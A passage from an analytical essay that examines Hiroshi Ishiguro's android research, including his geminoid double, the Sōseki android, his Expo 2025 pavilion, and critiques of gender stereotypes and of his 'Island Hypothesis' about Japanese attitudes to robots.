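The theory raises a problem for Ishiguro's language-model double. *Nautilus* writes that he "programmed" his books and interviews into it, which could mean that engineers trained the model further on them, or that the system looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model with each question. Either way, books and interviews mostly show how Ishiguro presents himself to readers and journalists. By his own account, that is only one of his personalities, and his family may know another.

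Ishiguro says many students like talking to the geminoid because it can answer any kind of question. No professor can do that, so most of the knowledge must come from the language model rather than from Ishiguro. These students therefore like the copy for an ability that Ishiguro himself lacks.

The geminoid could still help test his theory. People who know him in different roles could talk to it and judge how much it resembles the man they know. If his readers recognised him in it and his family did not, that would be some evidence that his personalities are distinct. That result would also count against his wish to stay identical to HI-1, because a person made of many personalities has no single version to preserve.

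### What is left when machines take over?

Ishiguro also expects the boundary between humans and machines to disappear as machines take over more human abilities. His 2014 column gives self-driving cars and talking household appliances as examples. In the 2015 interview, he asks what will be left of us and says the final goal of his research is to work out what a human is, and what he himself is.

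Ishiguro told Uchida that artificial limbs and transplants have shown that the body is no longer a key requirement for being human. In the 2016 lecture, which looked a thousand years ahead, he argued that humans evolve through both genes and technology, and that technology is far faster. He also argued that because organic bodies are finite, anyone who wants to win the game of survival must become inorganic. He thinks it may become possible to upload a human brain to a computer. He hypothesized that organic humans are merely a means of speeding up the universe's evolution towards intelligence.

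People who lose a leg remain human, but they were human before they lost it. The example of artificial limbs therefore does not show that someone could lose every organic part and remain human, or that a machine built from artificial parts would be human.

A self-driving car replaces an ability in a different sense, because it takes over a task that its passenger may still be able to do. Computers have played better chess than people for decades, but chess is still a human activity. Looking for what remains after machines replace human abilities could also miss what distinguishes humans, which may be the way their abilities work together. In his 2019 slides, Ishiguro describes how these abilities work together as what we still need to study.

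He has warned against comparing machines and people too quickly. In remarks for the Goethe-Institut, the German cultural organisation, he says that artificial intelligence solves problems differently from humans, and argues that we shouldn't say AI is becoming more human unless we study human intelligence. Yet in his 2014 column he wrote that machines become more human as technology advances. If a machine does a job by a quite different method, we learn little from its success about the people who used to do it.

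Brain uploading also fits badly with the attribution view. If a *kokoro* were only something that others see in a person, an upload that convinced the person's family would have preserved it. But someone deciding whether to be uploaded would surely also want to know whether they would go on experiencing anything.

### No definition, no boundary

Ishiguro also argues that humans and technology were never separate, a claim that doesn't depend on what happens in the future. In the interview with Jiang and colleagues, he mentions vaccines, artificial limbs and cars, and says that merging with technology is what distinguishes humans from animals. He told *Nautilus* that when a car he was renting in the United States broke down, he felt he had lost part of his body.

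People's dependence on tools doesn't remove the boundary between them, even though tools change how people live and think. Humans cannot live without plants either, and nobody concludes that the line between humans and plants is blurred. Ishiguro's *Nautilus* interviewer raised a different problem, that technology can cut off some human abilities while it enhances others. Ishiguro replied, "That is evolution," which leaves open whether people changed in this way would still be the humans he set out to study.

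He is also inconsistent about whether there is a definition of a human. In 2017 he told *Asian Scientist Magazine* that a human is "an animal who can use tools". This is too broad, since chimpanzees and some crows also use tools. In the later interviews, he says there is no definition, but he still says that technology sets us apart from other animals, which keeps most of the earlier definition.

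In a 2018 television documentary, the German philosopher Markus Gabriel took the opposite view, telling Ishiguro that humanoid robots were "a threat to the definition of human". When Jiang and Cheng raised this with Ishiguro, he asked to see the definition and said he might accept one if it was accurate and scientific. A biologist could define humans as members of the species *Homo sapiens*, which depends on descent and excludes every robot. Ishiguro would probably object that this defines people by their flesh, but he would then be asking who should count as one of us rather than asking for a scientific definition. That question is partly moral, so experiments with androids cannot settle it alone.

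Ishiguro welcomes the blurring of the boundary between humans and robots. He expects robots to become more autonomous and emotionally expressive until people accept them as human beings, and he describes the result as a new species living alongside us. People would then give these robots rights, or at least treat them with care and not destroy them. A robot's rights would therefore depend on how people see it, so people might protect an android that feels nothing because it looks human, but not a robot that can suffer but looks like a machine.

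### The pavilion at Expo 2025

Ishiguro presented this future to the public at Expo 2025 in Osaka, where eight producers each had a pavilion. His was called Future of Life. The magazine Discover Japan quotes his premise that humans are beings who expand life through science and technology.

*Future of Life*, a guide on Nippon.com, describes the pavilion's three zones, which had about thirty robots and avatars, some of them androids. The first zone covered the history of objects that Japanese people have treated as having life. The second showed people living with advanced technology fifty years from now, in societies and with products imagined by various companies and creators, according to ATR's *Take part in the Expo from all over the world!* (2025). ATR also offered a tour in which visitors explored the pavilion through a robot. The last zone was set a thousand years ahead. hube magazine's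 *The Future of Life pavilion at Expo 2025 Japan unveils new horizons* describes the theme of the final space as an existence in which consciousness may have evolved beyond the body.

Osaka University (2025) published comments from senior staff who had visited the pavilion, one of whom wrote that the exhibit makes people reflect on what it means to be human. These are polite remarks from Ishiguro's colleagues, so they are weak evidence of what the general public took away. PR TIMES's *The Expo Experience Finally Comes to Tokyo* (2026) announced an updated version of the pavilion in Tokyo from July 2026, with new scenarios and a chance to interact with androids.

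The exhibition began with objects that people treat as alive and ended with life beyond the body, which made the second idea look like a continuation of the first. The two are very different, because treating a doll as alive takes only a certain attitude and doesn't require being wrong about dolls, while no change of attitude would allow a consciousness to leave a body.

The exhibition also presented a more hopeful view of human choice than Ishiguro's lecture had. GBRC's *2025年日本国際博覧会 パビリオン・施設の紹介* (2025) gives the pavilion's theme as people designing for themselves the life they want to live. In 2016 he had described the same thousand years as the work of genes that drive humans to survive by turning themselves into machines. If that is right, people can design much less of their lives than the pavilion suggested.

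## Do androids show what people are like, or what their maker and his culture think?

Someone has to decide what an android looks like, what it talks about and what it will never do. If those decisions come from Ishiguro, his clients or their society, researchers who study reactions to the android may learn about its makers' ideas rather than about human beings in general. The android of the novelist Natsume Sōseki (1867–1916) is a good first case because its makers wrote down many of their choices and argued over one of them.

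### The Sōseki android

Osaka University announced a finished android of Natsume Sōseki in *Android portrait of literary legend Natsume Soseki completed* (2016). Ishiguro's partners at Nishogakusha University in Tokyo, where Sōseki had studied Chinese classics as a boy, showed it to the press on 8 December 2016. In March 2026 Ishiguro told Nautilus that "we are making a Geminoid of him", which sounds like a new project, though he may have meant a newer version. His partners were already looking back by then. A report from Nishogakusha University (2026) covers the android's nine years and includes an essay on the student club's last year without it.

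Nishogakusha University's *「漱石アンドロイド」プロジェクト 2016年度 共同研究報告書* (2017) describes how the team built the Sōseki android. They based the head on a death mask and the body's proportions on photographs. Sōseki's grandson Fusanosuke Natsume, who is almost the same height, recorded about ten hours of speech for the voice. The team could find no record of Sōseki's skin colour, so they used a description from his novel *I Am a Cat*, in which the cat remarks on its master's yellowish complexion. They also wanted the android to smile, but the only photograph of Sōseki smiling may have been retouched. They relied on his friends' memoirs instead and gave the android a gentle smile, which audiences liked.

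Yamaguchi, a literature professor on the team, was surprised by how little the memoirs contain about Sōseki's body. Literary scholars usually read memoirs for revealing anecdotes, and he noticed the gap only when he had to supply physical details for the android. This is how the constructive approach is supposed to work, although his discovery is about how people write about authors rather than about Sōseki himself.

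The team also had to give the android a character. According to Nishogakusha University's *「漱石アンドロイド」プロジェクト 2017 共同研究報告書*, it speaks as a man of letters and a public figure, has a sense of humour, avoids attacking anyone and does not give definitive interpretations of Sōseki's works. When the team took it to Matsuyama, where Sōseki had taught and which inspired his novel *Botchan*, they kept criticism of the city out of its own remarks, though it did read aloud a passage in which the novel's hero is rude about the place.

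Ishiguro explains his own approach in an essay in the same report. A statue cannot move, so people have to imagine what the person was like. He thinks they mostly imagine good things, as they do with the Telenoid. An android that talks can ruin this effect with one stupid remark. It may show a little of a great man's private side, which makes him more human, but not too much. He warns that an android that fails to inspire people will probably end up in a storeroom.

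This was the policy he proposed when his team argued over Sōseki's domestic violence. The *Nautilus* interviewer, who found it "reductive", had recently visited a friend whose father had just died. The friend had told wonderful and horrible stories about him, with both love and hate. Ishiguro returned to his technical reason, that nobody can yet build a machine with several personalities, and said that a more realistic Sōseki could follow.

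His two reasons for leaving out Sōseki's violence lead to different androids. If the only obstacle is technical, engineers should add the violence as soon as they can, but if the android is a kind of statue, they should never add it. The technical reason is also weaker than it sounds, because an android that can recite a lecture could recite a relative's account of Sōseki's temper without having several personalities. Treating the android as a statue makes sense when it speaks at school ceremonies, but it is a poor way to find out what Sōseki was like.

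In an essay for the Sōseki android project's first report, Ishiguro argued that literary scholars could reconstruct the author more precisely by pooling their opinions in the android. If the android then influenced people in Sōseki's place, he wrote, it would have Sōseki's personality and become the Sōseki of today.

He said the most important reason for the project was that nobody alive has spoken to Sōseki, but this also makes the android hard to correct. People can compare HI-1 with Ishiguro, and fans of the storyteller Katsura Beichō can compare Ishiguro's android of him with the performances they remember. Many pupils in Matsuyama said it was as if Sōseki himself had been speaking, but they can only have been comparing the android with the idea of him they already had. Sōseki's grandson thinks people may one day mistake his own voice for Sōseki's.

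People can therefore learn more about Sōseki's reputation than about Sōseki from an edited copy. Yamaguchi wanted to study how that reputation forms by finding out which features make people say the android is like or unlike him. The editing could even help if researchers varied it, for example by telling only one of two audiences about the violence.

The android's makers learned something about people in general when it failed. Shimada (2019), a linguist on the team, describes an experiment in which people were to talk with the android face to face. The conversations did not work, and the team had to redesign the experiment after the first trials. Shimada attributes much of the failure to the android's speech, which the team had written for lectures, while ordinary conversation depends on adjusting one's words to the listener. Nobody on the team had chosen this result, so it cannot simply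 reflect their opinions.

### Female androids

Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, argues that Japanese roboticists assign genders to their machines based on rigid ideas about women and men. She calls this "posthuman sexism", according to *Jennifer Robertson Posthuman Sexism in Japan*, MIT Comparative Media Studies' summary of one of her talks.

Her criticism does not apply equally to all of Ishiguro's androids. In *Tomoko Tamari interviews Jennifer Robertson on Robo-Sexism in Japan*, Tamari asked her in 2010 about his female androids, including one whose face he had based on that of the average young Japanese woman. Robertson called HI-1 an exception because it copies a particular man, whereas roboticists otherwise prefer generic "Japanese" faces. An average face is not necessarily neutral, because somebody has to choose whose faces go into it. Robertson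 thinks that roboticists are reproducing a conventional idea of Japanese identity along with conventional gender roles.

Odori (2022), a historian, extends the criticism to female androids' jobs. In Japan they work as receptionists, guides, announcers, models and pop idols, but none has appeared as a company president, a university head or a supreme court judge. He blames the bias of the men who plan, build and order them. Many of his examples come from other makers, but one is Ishiguro's ERICA, which people called "too beautiful" when it appeared in 2015.

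Odori also describes a Valentine's display in 2012, where a female android sat in a department-store window holding chocolate. He identifies it as ERICA, but his own dates rule that out, so it must have been an earlier android. This was probably the display Ishiguro discussed in his 2016 lecture, where passers-by smiled back at the android, though nobody knows whether they would have smiled at HI-1.

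Ishiguro has a possible answer to Robertson's criticism. He told Google Arts & Culture in 2019 that he was building female, male, elderly, young, neutral and mechanical-looking androids to compare how they perform in different situations. If he gave the same words to a male and a female android, he could measure the stereotypes that Robertson criticises. But the finding he reported from this work was about imagination, not gender. The scanner experiment, the blinking experiments and the test of who was speaking all used androids that look like young women, so their results may not hold for an android that looks like an old man.

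Odori would allow very lifelike androids in psychology and neuroscience but discourage them in public life. Robertson is more doubtful about the research itself. She says roboticists "almost uniformly claim" to be asking what a human being is, and gives the example of CB2, a child robot that engineers built from data on child development and then used to study child development. The engineers may only get back the knowledge they put in. The failed conversations with the Sōseki android show that a machine can still surprise its builders, but its face and job are less likely to surprise them because they chose both.

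### The Island Hypothesis

In a 2017 book, Robertson reports that when she raised the subject of women and work, Japanese roboticists often cut her off by calling it a Western way of thinking. Ishiguro also draws a broad contrast between Japan and the West, but he uses it to explain why Japan accepts humanlike robots. He described this explanation, his "Island Hypothesis", to Uchida in the Google Arts & Culture interview. He said Japan is a small island with a homogeneous society, and the same royal family has ruled it for almost 2,000 years. In his view, the Japanese are therefore like one big family whose members help each other find a role, and they don't worry about telling robots from humans.

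In 2026 Ishiguro also said that Europeans believe in "human divinity" and set humans apart from nature, while the Japanese regard humans as part of nature and can feel something human in many places, such as a shrine. He thinks this is why the Japanese can build a robot to find out what humanity is without first defining it, and why they "never hesitate to accept a new technology".

This hypothesis creates a problem for Ishiguro's view that robots are a mirror for understanding humans. If Japanese people do treat robots differently from everyone else, experiments in Osaka may show how Japanese people react to androids rather than how people in general do. If they don't, the experiments may apply more widely, but the hypothesis has nothing to explain.

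It is also a weak explanation. Britain is an island with an old monarchy too, yet Ishiguro contrasts Europeans with the Japanese. A society that feels like a family might just as easily be wary of newcomers. Robertson calls Japan's ethnic homogeneity a myth, and says that supporters of humanoid robots promote them as a way to reduce the need for immigrants. She also discusses the city of Nanto, which in 2011 entered Paro, a robot seal, in a family register. Foreign residents, by contrast, cannot have such a register unless they become Japanese citizens.

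There are other explanations for any Japanese fondness for robots. Okamoto (2013) describes several from the researcher Naho Kitano. Japan welcomed Western technology as a form of enlightenment in the late nineteenth century, its comics later made robots into heroes, and its factories bought more robots after the war than any other country's. Kitano also mentions animism, the belief that objects can have souls.

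### Are the Japanese friendlier to robots?

The philosopher Makoto Kureha doubts that there is much to explain. In *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), Kureha (2021) criticises "techno-animism", the theory that Japanese religious traditions lead people to see souls in machines and so to get on well with them.

Kureha never names Ishiguro or discusses the Island Hypothesis, which relies on family feeling rather than souls. He does quote Minoru Asada and Kohei Ogawa, who worked on the Sōseki android, as roboticists with similar views. Kureha's 2022 slides show that he worked in Ishiguro's laboratory from 2018 to 2020 and that the paper came from a research programme Ishiguro led. This may be why he left Ishiguro out, but it also means Ishiguro's programme supported a criticism of an idea popular among his colleagues.

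Kureha separates believing that objects have souls from being friendly to them, since someone can treat a television as alive and still hit it. He finds some support for a difference in belief in surveys where Japanese students were more likely than British, Irish or American students to say that things can have souls.

The evidence on friendliness gives the theory much less support. When Bartneck and colleagues compared seven countries in 2007, the Americans were the most positive about robots, and the Japanese were less positive than the researchers had expected. A 2014 study found Japanese and European students equally positive. In 2009, MacDorman and colleagues found that Japanese university staff gave more favourable answers than American staff on a questionnaire, but the difference disappeared in a test of automatic associations. Kureha acknowledges that the Japanese staff may have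 felt more pressure to sound positive.

Most of these studies asked about robots in general, and several used only students or academics. Results for humanlike robots are more relevant to Ishiguro's claim, but they are mixed. Two studies found that Japanese people liked them more than Europeans did, while a third, from 2017, found that Americans felt more comfortable with them than Japanese people did.

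The supposed contrast between European and Japanese views of nature is no better supported. In a survey of students in Japan, Britain and Ireland, over 70 per cent of students, whatever their nationality or religion, agreed that humans, animals and plants are all the same kind of being. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Europeans believe in human divinity and Japanese people do not.

Kureha argues that praising a special Japanese attitude can also do harm. It may distract from problems such as the gender stereotypes that Robertson describes. It may also encourage people to treat robots as living things, which would let a manufacturer exploit their affection by claiming that a robot "needs" some expensive extra. He thinks treating robots as living things is usually harmless, and he warns against exaggerating these dangers. He advises roboticists to rely on evidence, partly because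 they will need it if unfounded fears about robots spread.

### How readers have judged the project

The reviewer for Asian Review of Books thought *How Human Is Human?* shows less about being human than about "just how different Japan can at times be". The reviewer argued that Western researchers favour digital images over silicone bodies, and that someone who wants to be in two places at once could just use Zoom.

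Judging a country by one roboticist is risky, however. Poulton, who has translated the android plays, points out that nobody outside Ishiguro's laboratory carries one of his small communication robots, in Japan or anywhere else. Many of the oddities that struck the reviewer, such as the cosmetic surgery to match HI-1, are better evidence about Ishiguro than about the Japanese.

Poulton admires Ishiguro's curiosity and his work with artists, neurologists and linguists, and calls him "a pure scientist". But he also objects that "Simulation isn't identity", and that *ningen rashisa*, the quality of seeming human, is not humanity. This objection goes further than saying that attributing a mind to something doesn't give it one, because it also applies to the body and the person. If Poulton is right, Ishiguro and Nishio cannot define a human by appearance, and we could learn only what makes something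 seem human, even from a perfect android. Poulton adds that Ishiguro readily admits he has not solved the mystery.

McCarty (2021), an emeritus professor at King's College London, highly recommends the book in *robotics and neuroculturalism*, a message to a digital humanities discussion list. He values its reflections on how sight, sound, touch and smell affect people's relations with robots, which he thinks AI researchers have neglected, but finds the technical papers on android science much less interesting. McCarty thus sees Ishiguro's strength as observing his own experience, which is also where Ishiguro's choices and personality have the most influence.

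The Faculty of Arts at Aarhus University in Denmark gave Ishiguro an honorary doctorate in 2021. The university's *Honorary doctorate 2021* (2021) praises him as a leading figure in social robotics who explores philosophical questions about human nature and studies how people interact with androids to understand the conditions for love and spirituality. Aarhus philosophers had worked with him for about a decade and used his robots since 2012, so they knew the work well but were not detached judges. The university honoured him for the questions he asks and for bringing engineers and humanities scholars together, and the announcement does not mention any particular discovery about human beings.
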